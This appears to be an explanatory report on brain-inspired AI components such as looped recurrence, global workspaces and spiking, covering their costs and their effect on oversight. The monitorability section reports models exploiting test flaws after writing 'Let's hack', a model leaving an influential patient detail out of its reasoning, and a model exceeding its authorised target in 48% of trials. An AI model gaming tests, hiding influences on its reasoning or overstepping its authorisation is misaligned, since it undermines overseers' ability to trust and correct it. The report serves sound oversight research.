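# Brain-inspired AI architectures and their effects on capability and safety

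## The components and the models they are added to

A brain-inspired component is a part of an AI system whose design is based on a claim about how brains process information. The main ones are recurrence, which sends information through the same circuitry more than once; a global workspace, a small shared store that broadcasts its contents to the rest of the system; a world model, which predicts the results of actions; and memory that keeps learning after training ends. Researchers add these components in the hope of improving performance. Anyone deciding whether to approve one needs to know how much it improves performance and how much it reduces people's ability to oversee the system.

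Both questions arose in September 2026 over Astra, a model that OpenAI was about to release. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported that part of the model used "recurrent depth", which runs some of the network's layers several times before producing any output. This reduces the computing power each prompt needs, but it also moves some of the model's reasoning out of readable text. Several safety researchers objected, some more to the precedent than to Astra itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that models' reasoning might well become harder to read, though for reasons that do not depend on architecture. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, he also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Whether this is reassuring depends on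 what depth is and why models reason in text.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original design). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, calculates how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes their information into its vector in proportion. When a language model generates text, attention takes information only from earlier tokens. The second part, a feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately.

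Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what was there, a step that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes as

X̄ = X + MultiHeadAttention(X)

where X stands for the vectors on their way in. The vector is therefore a running record that every layer edits, and later layers can still read the original input and the output of all earlier layers, as *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) points out. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token and picks one. This is a forward pass. The new token joins the input, and the next pass starts again from the bottom layer.

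The designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so the model uses the same number for hard and easy questions. The 2017 transformer had six in each of its two stacks, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. Each layer can do a very large number of calculations in parallel, but a step that needs the result of a previous step has to wait for the next layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can do in one pass through the layers.

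### Why models reason in writing

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests small transformers on word problems of finite groups. One problem in this family is to find the final order of five cards after a long list of shuffles. Each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. Combining shuffles in pairs shortens the work, but the number of successive steps still grows with the list, while the model's number of layers stays fixed. Models that could write out intermediate steps reached perfect accuracy at every input length, but they fell to chance when the experimenters erased those steps. Models that had to answer at once failed in the way theory predicts as soon as the input was too long for their number of layers.

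The intermediate text is the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the general result behind the card example. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that constant-depth circuits with a polynomial number of simple logic gates can solve. Each token the transformer writes allows another pass through its layers. With T steps of chain of thought, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve, provided the size of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length.

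*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a transformer's written reasoning can help people oversee it. A transformer can pass information from a later layer back to an earlier one only by writing a token. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory and which people can read. The paper gives two reasons why this text might expose bad behaviour. Models need to reason in writing on hard tasks (necessity), and they often do so anyway on easier ones (propensity), though training can change that habit. The text is legible because models learn from human writing and tend to go on using words as people do. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors that read the chain of thought do better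 than monitors that see only actions, and that leading models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

The argument from necessity shows only that some of the reasoning must be in the text. An incriminating part could stay outside it, and a harmful act that takes little reasoning may leave no trace at all. *Ceiling of a Task* notes that the chain can do its computational work without being faithful or readable. Most importantly, the argument holds for only one architecture. If a component feeds information back through the model without turning it into text, the model has less need to write out its reasoning, and whether it does so depends more on habit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this necessity by the longest computation a model can do without a readable step. For a standard transformer,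 that length is proportional to the number of layers, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026).

### Four claims about brains

**Feedback loops.** A transformer passes signals through its layers in one direction, but in the brain's ventral stream, the series of cortical areas that recognises objects, every forward connection has at least one companion running sideways or back, according to Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*. Experimenters can disrupt the return signals by flashing a second pattern just after an image, which impairs recognition of difficult images but not simple ones. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, which combines electrical recordings and brain scans of human volunteers,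 finds that recurrent activity shifts a later visual area from representing moderately complex features to representing more complex ones.

The corresponding AI component is recurrence. Its current form in language models is the looped model, which applies the same layers several times within one forward pass. Networks do not necessarily benefit from feedback just because brains use it. Maniquet and colleagues compared fifteen image-recognition networks, some with feedback and some without, on pictures cluttered, covered or scrambled in sixteen ways. Larger networks performed better. Recurrence helped the networks approach human accuracy, but no more than extra layers did.

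**A limited broadcast store.** In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that draws partly on early AI programs. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* compares the workspace to a company's staff meeting. Many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel and compete to put information into a common store, which holds only a few items at a time and makes them available to all the other processes. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed a neural version of the theory. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes how, in this version, neurons with long-range fibres link the front of the brain with regions further back. According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, a signal that is strong and lasting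 enough makes this network "ignite" into activity that sustains itself.

AI researchers borrow the global workspace architecture and can leave aside the question of consciousness. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal values its bottleneck because a system that cannot keep track of everything has to find the simple underlying rules. The neuroscience is less settled than the engineering proposals can make it sound. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested the two theories against criteria that both camps had accepted beforehand. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), summarising the results for 256 participants, reports that the frontal ignition workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared did not occur, although the same sites had responded strongly when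 the image appeared. Supporters of the theory interpret the data differently. A bottleneck could still help a machine even if the theory turned out to be wrong about people, but resemblance to the brain would then be a poor reason to build one.

**Internal prediction.** A third claim is that the brain continually predicts its input and passes on the errors. Neurons high in the ventral stream keep changing their response while an animal views an unchanging picture, and *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* finds this pattern consistent with such error signals. This is weak evidence, since other kinds of circuit might also produce changing responses. The AI component, the world model, goes beyond the claim by predicting how the environment changes given an action, which a system can use to plan. In AI researcher Yann LeCun's design, a coordinating module uses the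 predictor to test a list of imagined actions and looks for the one with the desired outcome. The predictor should keep relevant details, such as a car's position and speed, and ignore irrelevant ones, such as ripples on puddles. LeCun told Scientific American that he was inspired by basic psychology, specifically people's ability to run thought experiments, so his design draws more on behaviour than on neurons.

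**Fast and slow memory.** Anything that learns has to take in new facts quickly without damaging what it already knows. The theory of complementary learning systems holds that the brain divides this job between two structures. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, stores each episode immediately and keeps it separate from others, while the neocortex slowly learns what many episodes have in common. Recordings from animals support part of this theory. As *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* recounts, patterns of hippocampal activity from waking behaviour recur at higher speed during rest. But the division may be less clean than the theory suggests. People also pick up regularities within minutes, and Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, argue that the hippocampus itself contains both a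 fast and a slower pathway.

An ordinary language model has only the slow half. Its stored knowledge stops changing when training ends, and it retains later information only while that information is in its context window. The theory suggests adding a second memory that keeps learning while people use the system. The model would then continue to change after safety testing, so customers would be using a somewhat different model from the one that was tested.

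### Three kinds of oversight

This report separates three properties that proposals often treat as a single quantity called "transparency" or "safety". Interpretability is how well people can use a model's internal states to work out what it computes. Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Controllability is how well people can set, limit, correct or stop what a model does.

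*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a language model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer but leaves out something that influenced it. The model received a patient's details and chose among several diagnoses. The experimenters compared its answers with and without a detail such as the patient's sex. If the model were right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, that detail would have influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. They then looked only at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without a chain of thought. The patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned it.

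Monitorability is poor on this point, even though the model needed its chain of thought. Bürger and colleagues say that identifying the key influences inside the computation would take significant advances in interpretability. Control, however, is easy. A clinic that does not want sex to affect diagnoses can remove it from the record, though the model would then make fewer correct diagnoses.

Astra is a larger case of the same kind. OpenAI states in its safety overview that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, in which Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. That is a gain in control on this test, but the less people can see of why a model stayed within bounds, the less they can infer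 from the result about situations that nobody tested.

Terms vary between sources, and some can mislead. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) uses "CoT controllability" to mean a model's ability to steer its own written reasoning, so more controllability makes oversight harder. The paper also finds that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought, and it predicts that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent. Architecture is one of several factors that affect monitorability, which partly supports what Pachocki said about Astra in September.

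### What counts as a payoff

"Better performance" can refer to several quantities, and a component may improve one while worsening another. Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right. Data efficiency is how little experience it needs to reach a given accuracy, and researchers usually add a fast memory in the hope of improving it. For example, Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning*, add a hippocampus-like store to a network that learns by trial and error because critics say such networks need too much data. Running cost is the computation, memory and time that each answer takes, and a component can reduce one of these without reducing the others. A network that uses one layer twice stores fewer parameters than a network with two different layers, but it does about the same arithmetic.

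A benchmark result can reflect several gains while revealing little about the component's contribution. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also changed the training between the two models, so nobody can attribute the difference to recurrence without a matched comparison, which tests a model against a baseline with equal parameters, compute or effective depth (the number of layer applications in a pass, counting repeats).

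The fourth quantity is energy, which can't be inferred from the third alone because it depends on the chips as well as the network. A design that does less arithmetic can still save no energy if its steps must run in sequence and leave hardware idle. A claim that a component brings a machine closer to the brain's efficiency should therefore include a measurement in joules per completed task, on named hardware.

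## Turning a fact about the brain into a testable design

A brain-inspired component usually begins as a claim such as "the hippocampus replays recent experience, so our agent should too". No experiment could refute this claim, because it doesn't specify what the agent should do better, or better than what. A testable version specifies the fact about the brain, the component based on it, the task on which the component should help, the baseline, and the result that would make the designers abandon the component. For replay, the designers might predict that an agent trained on random samples of its stored experiences will master a game in half as many moves as an agent that uses each experience once, given the same network and amount of computation.

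A test of this kind shows whether the part helps, but not whether its likeness to the brain contributes to that benefit. That depends on whether the designers borrowed a name, a function or a mechanism from the brain.

### Names, functions and mechanisms

Designers borrow only a name from neuroscience when no fact about the brain constrains how they build the component that bears it. The transformer's attention is a disputed example. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that most cognitive neuroscientists use the word to mean selective processing guided by expectation or will. The transformer's version also multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward to do with neurons. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same operation emulates covert attention, the ability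 to attend to something without looking at it. One way to judge is to ask whether a new discovery about human attention would change the design. Nobody would need to redesign the transformer if covert attention turned out to work quite differently. An ablation would show that a transformer needs its attention layers, but it would not be evidence that neuroscience is a useful guide to design.

A borrowed function is a job that the brain does and the machine does by other means. If the function helps as claimed, removing the component that performs it should harm the tasks that need it and largely spare the rest. For example, removing a memory for single episodes should lower scores on questions that depend on one past event, but hardly affect scores on questions that need only general knowledge. If removing it lowers every score by the same amount, the memory was probably only adding capacity.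 Because only the function is borrowed, an ordinary database that does the same job should work about as well as a model of the hippocampus.

Someone who claims to have borrowed a mechanism from the brain is claiming that the brain's way of doing a job produces the gain. To test this, researchers can replace the brain-like method with a conventional one that does the same job at equal size and compute, then see whether the gain disappears. If it remains, neuroscience contributed at most the idea of doing that job. Few proposals include this test, so a "brain-inspired" label can overstate what the mechanism contributes, as it did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network.

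### Who led in three well-known cases

Neural networks came from neuroscience. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were trying to describe the nervous system when they showed that a network of all-or-none neurons could do simple logic, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Ideas from neuroscience have had a more mixed record in AI since then.

Convolution is the clearest success. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to an edge at one angle in one small part of the visual field, and other cells that tolerated small shifts in the edge's position. Kunihiko Fukushima built both kinds into an artificial network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained similar networks to read handwritten digits. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image, so it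 can detect the same feature anywhere. Neuroscience supplied part of this mechanism, but engineers added the exact reuse of one filter everywhere. The brain has no known way to copy a connection's strength from one place to another.

A simple experiment can test whether the feature borrowed from the brain explains a convolutional network's advantage. The experimenter shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way, so that neighbouring pixels are scattered. A fully connected network, which has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels, will learn as well as before. A convolutional network should lose its advantage, because its small filters can no longer find edges.

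Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay in the early 1990s so that learning agents could reuse experience that was hard to collect. This was before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published evidence in 1994 that sleeping rats replay waking activity in the hippocampus. In 2015, DeepMind researchers used replay in a network that learned Atari games and described the method as biologically inspired. When they removed replay, the network's score on Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10, which shows how much reusing past experience mattered. The result doesn't show that replaying experience the way the hippocampus does is useful, because the network sampled past moments at random, while the hippocampus often replays sequences in order. Showing that would require evidence that ordered replay works better than the same number of random samples.

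In temporal-difference learning the algorithm clearly came before the neural evidence. The method keeps an estimate V of the future reward expected in each situation, and corrects it after every step by the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, s the old situation, s′ the new one, and γ a discount on later rewards. Richard Sutton set out the general method in 1988, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn to associate a signal with food. Wolfram Schultz was meanwhile recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys. These neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice, and their firing dropped if the juice failed to come.

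The equation gives the same pattern. For a reward of 1 with nothing after it, V(s′) is 0. If the juice is a surprise, V(s) is also 0 and the error is 1. If the animal fully expects the juice, V(s) is 1 and the error is 0. If the expected juice does not arrive, the error is −1. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published this match in 1997. The algorithm drew on psychology, and the neuroscience came later. The match did not change how well the algorithm learned, but it gave neuroscience a theory of what dopamine neurons signal.

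Of these three cases, the neuroscience came first only for convolution, and that discovery is over sixty years old. Three famous cases are too few to give a success rate, particularly as failed borrowings are soon forgotten. But a citation analysis by the neuroscientist Renato Duarte, in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), also suggests that much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts.

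### Neuroscience as a guide

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis and colleagues, 2017) sets out the usual case for borrowing from the brain. The brain can suggest new algorithms, and it can validate existing ones, because an algorithm found in the brain is more likely to belong in a generally intelligent system. Dopamine is an example of validation. In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues added a target, an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial animal must deal with its surroundings as well as the real one does. The test sets a standard of behaviour but leaves open how to reach it. Zador conceded in a 2024 interview with Middlebrooks, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers are "almost a counter-example" to the field's successes.

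Rao and colleagues make the most specific recent proposal. They start from predictive coding, the idea that the brain is a predictor, and note that language models also learn by prediction. They report no new experiments but argue that today's models lack three things.

Rao and colleagues propose adding three features of the brain to language models. The first is action. A language model can write that an avocado is soft but has never pressed one. Under the proposal, it would have separate networks for choosing actions and for predicting their results, and the predictor would receive a copy of each chosen action, as happens in the brain. The second is compositional structure, the ability to break a task such as a trip to the grocery store into parts it can reuse on other trips. Current models hold their whole input in one flat window and often miss facts in the middle of it, so the proposal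 replaces the window with fast and slow stores. The third is episodic memory that the model can write to as well as read. The model would use prediction errors to help select which episodes to keep, and it would train on recombined episodes during an offline "sleep" phase.

Most of these ideas could be tested. One test would compare a memory that stores episodes chosen by prediction error with a memory of the same size filled at random. Another would compare separate networks for action and prediction with a single network of equal size on tasks new to both. A third would check whether fast and slow memory stores improve recall from the middle of a long document. Other parts of the argument are too vague to be proved wrong. Rao and colleagues count GPT-5's routing, which sends each input to a suitable model according to context and expected cost, as functionally similar to their brain-like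 hierarchy. By that standard, almost any modular system would qualify. They also expect their design to make AI safer, which would need separate evidence.

The best-known argument against this approach is Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made short-term gains by building in their own understanding of the problem, but then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. He is criticizing the use of human knowledge in general, not neuroscience in particular, and he lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision networks kept. Even convolution is partly a substitute for data. In 2020, Google researchers found that a transformer without it did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images, but matched or beat them after training on 300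 million. A component that helps a small model should therefore be compared with its baseline again at larger sizes, since its advantage may shrink.

Language followed a similar course. About a decade ago, recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier moments forward as the brain does, looked like the way forward. Transformers replaced them, partly because the error signal used to train a recurrent network can fade or explode as it travels back through a long sequence, a problem transformers avoid. The Transmitter adds that digital computers can easily do operations that neurons cannot, so there is little reason for the two to arrive at the same design. An October 2026 interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta, is also about this divergence. Yet The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) introduces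 the interview by suggesting that neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term.

Much of the disagreement is about constraints. Evolution shaped the brain to work with slow cells, short wiring and little energy, so its solutions are most likely to help a machine that faces similar limits. Energy seems the most promising candidate for a shared limit.

### An energy claim worked through

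Neurons in the brain communicate by brief pulses, or spikes, and use less energy when they are silent. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, applied this idea to language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They began with an existing transformer, Qwen2.5-7B, and replaced most of its attention with cheaper kinds that look only at recent tokens or compress the past into a store of fixed size. They also added spike coding, which turns the values entering the network's large multiplications into whole-number spike counts:

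s = round(x / V), where V = mean(|x|) / k

Here x is the original value, V is the threshold for firing, and k is a setting, normally 3. With k at 3, a value twice the average size becomes a count of 6. A chip designed for spikes would convert this count into a short series of pulses, each of which triggers an addition instead of a multiplication. On an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the count stays a whole number and no spikes occur.

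A second paper, by Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, adds a circuit simulation. The main results of the two papers rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Result | Hardware | Baseline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token 26.5 times sooner, 1 million tokens of input | Nvidia H100 GPUs | Qwen2.5-7B | Measured |
| First token over 100 times sooner, 4 million tokens | Nvidia H100 GPUs | Qwen2.5-7B | Baseline extrapolated |
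| 97.7% less energy per operation | No chip; published figures for 45 nm technology | 16-bit multiply-and-add | Calculated |
| 85.2% less energy per operation | No chip; the same figures | 8-bit multiply-and-add | Calculated |
| 46.5% less power | 28 nm circuit at 500 MHz | 8-bit circuit | Simulated |

The speed-up comes from the new attention, not the spikes. In an ablation on a smaller model, the new attention alone cut the wait for the first token from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds on an input of 128,000 tokens, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.8 to 56.1. Spike coding alone did not change the wait and lowered the score slightly, to 61.2. Pan and colleagues compare the new attention to human memory, but the ablation does not depend on that likeness.

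The energy figures come from a short calculation. The 7-billion-parameter model produces 1.13 spikes per value on average, and each spike requires one 8-bit addition, which uses about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The total is 0.034 picojoules per value, which is 97.7% less than a 16-bit multiply-and-add (1.5 picojoules) and 85.2% less than an 8-bit one (0.23 picojoules). The 85.2% figure is the fairer of the two because any transformer can move from 16 to 8 bits without spikes, and that move alone accounts for 1.27 of the 1.47 picojoules saved in the 97.7% figure.

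Even that figure covers only arithmetic. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the circuits that detect and route spikes, and assumes that a chip can avoid fetching weights for silent channels, which make up 18.4% of the total. Reading memory can easily take more energy than everything else. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for spiking transformers, estimates that reading one bit from a 16-megabyte cache takes 3.12 picojoules, or about 25 for an 8-bit weight. If a chip fetched every weight afresh, the conventional 8-bit operation would use about 25.2 picojoules and the spiking one, skipping the silent channels, about 20.4, a saving of 19%. If the conventional chip skipped the same zeros, the saving would fall to less than 1%. Real chips reuse weights, so these numbers don't describe any actual device, but they show how much the result depends on memory access, which the original estimate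 omits. *STEP* found that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy than a low-precision one for arithmetic, but more in total.

In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) apply the test for a borrowed mechanism by comparing the same network with and without spikes. A neuron that signals by the number of spikes it fires in T time steps can send T + 1 different values, so the conventional version needs log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, or three bits for five steps. In their model of a typical brain-inspired chip, the five-step spiking version uses less energy only if fewer than about 5.7% of the possible spikes occur. They also ran the model with spike rates measured in an image-recognition network. With three steps, the spiking version used 1.3% less energy than the conventional one, and with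 seven it used more than twice as much. SpikingBrain fires in about 31% of its time slots. That rate is not directly comparable, because its spikes stand for binary digits and each carries more information, but there is no reason to assume a saving at a rate that high.

The simulated circuit is the best evidence in favour of spikes. It drew 317 milliwatts against 593 for the 8-bit version and took up 70.6% less area. But power is energy per second, so the spiking circuit would use as much energy as the 8-bit one if it took 1.87 times as long to do the same work. It also reads its weights from outside the circuit, so the power figure appears to exclude external memory. A convincing test would measure joules per answer for the whole model on a spiking chip, against an 8-bit model with the same attention and equal accuracy. An organisation that runs its models on GPUs has no reason to expect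 spike coding to save more energy than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic.

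## Adding recurrence: how looped models work

Recurrence in a language model can run over time or over depth. The recurrent networks that transformers replaced work over time, updating a stored state with each token and carrying it to the next. A looped model works over depth, repeating its layers on the same token before it predicts the next one.

Both kinds of recurrence resemble something in the cortex. A recurrent network carries activity from one moment to the next, as the brain does, but it gives every token a single update, however hard the token is. Recurrence over depth is closer to the feedback in the ventral stream, which acts while the same picture is still in view. The designers of looped models have borrowed the function of this feedback, taking more steps on the same input, but not the brain's mechanism. The cortex has separate fibres for return signals, with their own connection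 strengths, and all its areas work at once. A looped model feeds the finished output of its last repeated layer back into the first one, then runs the same layers again.

A model can also combine the two kinds of recurrence. *LT2* (2026) describes models whose loop over depth contains layers that carry a state from token to token.

### One prediction, step by step

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Part of their motivation was that much human thought happens in recurrent firing patterns before a person utters a word. Huginn has two entry layers, a core of four layers that it repeats, and two exit layers. It predicts a token as follows:

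1. The entry layers turn the input tokens into vectors, e.
2. The model fills a working state, s(0), with random numbers.
3. The core combines the state with e and produces a new state. It repeats this step as often as the operator chooses.
4. The exit layers turn the final state into a probability for each possible next token.

The third step is the looped update rule:

s(r+1) = F(s(r), e)

Here r counts the loops and F is the core, which uses the same weights in every loop. Inside F, the model joins s(r) and e end to end, which gives 10,560 numbers per token. A learned matrix reduces these to 5,280, and the core's four layers process the result. Huginn stores eight layers, but with 32 loops its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

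An old method for finding square roots has the same form. It finds the root of e by starting from any positive guess s and repeatedly replacing it with (s + e/s)/2. For e = 2, a first guess of 1 gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. A first guess of 3 gives 1.8333, 1.4621, 1.4150 and then 1.4142. The rule uses e at every step because the guess alone doesn't determine which number's root to find. Geiping and colleagues give the same reason for feeding e into every loop, a practice called input injection. They start from random numbers to encourage the model to reach the same result from any starting point.

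During training, the researchers chose the number of loops at random, averaging about 32 but occasionally going much higher, so that the exit layers would learn to decode the state after different numbers of loops. To save memory, they sent the error signal back through only the last eight loops.

On many tokens, the trained model's state settles, as the square-root method's estimate does. On others, such as a number in a maths problem, it circles through a repeating path or drifts steadily in one direction. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the outcome depends partly on input injection and on normalisation, the rescaling of vectors to a standard size. Under one common arrangement of normalisation, the state can keep growing without injection. With injection, it usually settles but sometimes oscillates.

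### What looping saves and what it costs

Nanbeige4.2-3B and Ouro are simpler than Huginn because they loop their whole stack of layers. The Nanbeige LLM Lab (2026), part of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes its model in *Nanbeige4.2-3B*. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a joint project of ByteDance and several universities. In Ouro the token vectors enter only at the start, so the rule shortens to s(r+1) = F(s(r)). Raschka, who writes about language-model design, calculates the number of layer applications for both models, and the other rows follow from that number.

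| | Nanbeige4.2-3B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers stored | 22 | 48 |
| Passes through them | 2 | 4 |
| Layer applications | 44 | 192 |
| Weights in the layers | About 3 billion | About 2.5 billion |
| Weights if every application had its own layer | About 6 billion | About 10 billion |
| Layer computation, against a single pass | 2 times | 4 times |
| Attention cache, against a single pass | 2 times | 4 times |

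Ouro 2.6B therefore needs only as much storage as a 48-layer model but does as much computation as a 192-layer one. It also takes longer to answer than a 48-layer model, because each loop can start only after the previous one finishes. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that this delay grows in proportion to the number of loops.

Looping increases the memory needed for the attention cache, which is the drawback people most easily overlook. The cache stores vectors called keys and values so that the model can attend to earlier tokens without reprocessing them. Each loop processes a different state, so it produces different keys and values. Usually, each loop reads only the entries that the same loop stored for earlier tokens, a rule that *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) states formally. The model therefore needs a separate set of entries for every loop.

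Each time Ouro 2.6B applies a layer to a token, it stores a key and a value of 2,048 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that takes 8,192 bytes, so the 192 layer applications per token add 1.5 MiB to the cache. This is twice the 768 KiB that *LoopKV* (2026) gives for Ouro 1.4B, which has half as many layers. The larger model's weights take up about 5.2 gigabytes, so the cache is larger than the weights after roughly 3,300 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, the cache reaches 48 GiB, compared with 12 GiB for a single pass through the same layers. Ouro lacks grouped-query attention, a common method of shrinking the cache by sharing keys and values within a layer, so other looped models may need less memory.

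These figures suggest that looping is more worth considering for a phone that handles short prompts than for a server with many long conversations. The phone benefits from smaller weights. On the server, all users share one copy of the weights but each conversation needs its own cache, so memory may run out sooner than it would with an ordinary model that stores more weights in fewer layers. NVIDIA's Dory-4B limits this problem. It runs 20 attention layers four times, but 15 of them attend only to a window of recent tokens, so their part of the cache stops growing.

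Memory can be a problem on small devices too. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, Halloran (2026) ran Nanbeige on a laptop with 32 GiB of memory and found it could not take prompts much longer than 4,096 tokens. He attributes this to the second pass, which he says doubles peak attention memory, though he did not test an unlooped version. Processing the prompt in pieces of 256 tokens raised the limit to 11,231 tokens but slowed the model. Even then, it completed only three of ten easy file-handling tasks, and six of the seven failures came from running out of memory.

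### Where to loop and what to feed in

Huginn and Ouro differ in several ways at once, so comparing the finished models cannot show which difference matters. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed an Ouro-style model into a Huginn-style one, one step at a time. Every version stored 28 layers and 730 million parameters, applied layers 112 times, and was trained on the same 336 billion tokens.

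Huang and colleagues first moved the loop to the middle layers. The model ran its first eight layers once, the middle 12 eight times, and the last eight once, whereas it had previously run all 28 layers four times. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 20.8 to 32.8, but its scores on tests of stored knowledge showed no consistent change. They suggest that the middle layers can specialise in refining the model's internal state when other layers process the input and produce the output.

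Input injection helped on tasks that depend on details in the prompt. It added about five points on one programming test and four on another, but lowered the MATH500 score by 3.6 points. This may be because a long calculation has to move away from its starting point, and injection keeps pulling the state back. A designer might therefore want injection for a coding assistant but test it carefully before using it in a mathematics model.

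Random starting states did not help overall. Compared with starting from e, they raised two of the ten scores by more than a point and lowered four. Huang and colleagues did not test whether random starts make the model more robust to extra loops, which is one of the main arguments for using them. They also did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

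Huang and colleagues' last variant borrowed from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has one state that changes quickly and another that changes slowly, imitating the different timescales on which brain areas work. They added this pair of states while keeping the parameters and the number of core applications the same. Three scores rose by more than a point and three fell, including MATH500, which dropped from 29.2 to 22.0. This is evidence that the two timescales don't improve performance, although both states shared one set of layers in this test, whereas the original model gives each its own.

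### How many loops, and when to stop

More loops let a model perform more steps that each depend on the last, but they take more time and make training harder. The Nanbeige lab chose two loops because adding more brought only marginal gains, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. Zhu and colleagues started training Ouro with eight loops, saw sudden jumps in the training loss, and cut the number to four.

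A fixed number of loops is simple and makes compute use predictable, but the model uses as much compute on an easy token as on a hard one. The Universal Transformer of 2018 was designed to avoid this waste. Raschka explains that after each step, a small trained function gives every position a halting probability. The model adds up each position's probabilities and stops working on that position once the sum passes a threshold or the model reaches a maximum number of steps.

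Ouro's exit gate works in a similar way. After loop t it estimates λ(t), the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

1 − (1 − λ(1))(1 − λ(2)) … (1 − λ(n))

and the model uses the first loop at which this reaches a threshold q. Suppose the gate gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 for the first three loops. The totals are then 0.3, 0.65 and 0.86, so a threshold of 0.6 stops the model after two loops and a threshold of 0.8 after three. The operator can change q without retraining.

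Such a gate is hard to train because it favours later loops, which usually predict better at first. Those loops then receive more training and improve further, until the gate always chooses the last one. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its choices across loops. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only when another loop reduces the prediction error enough.

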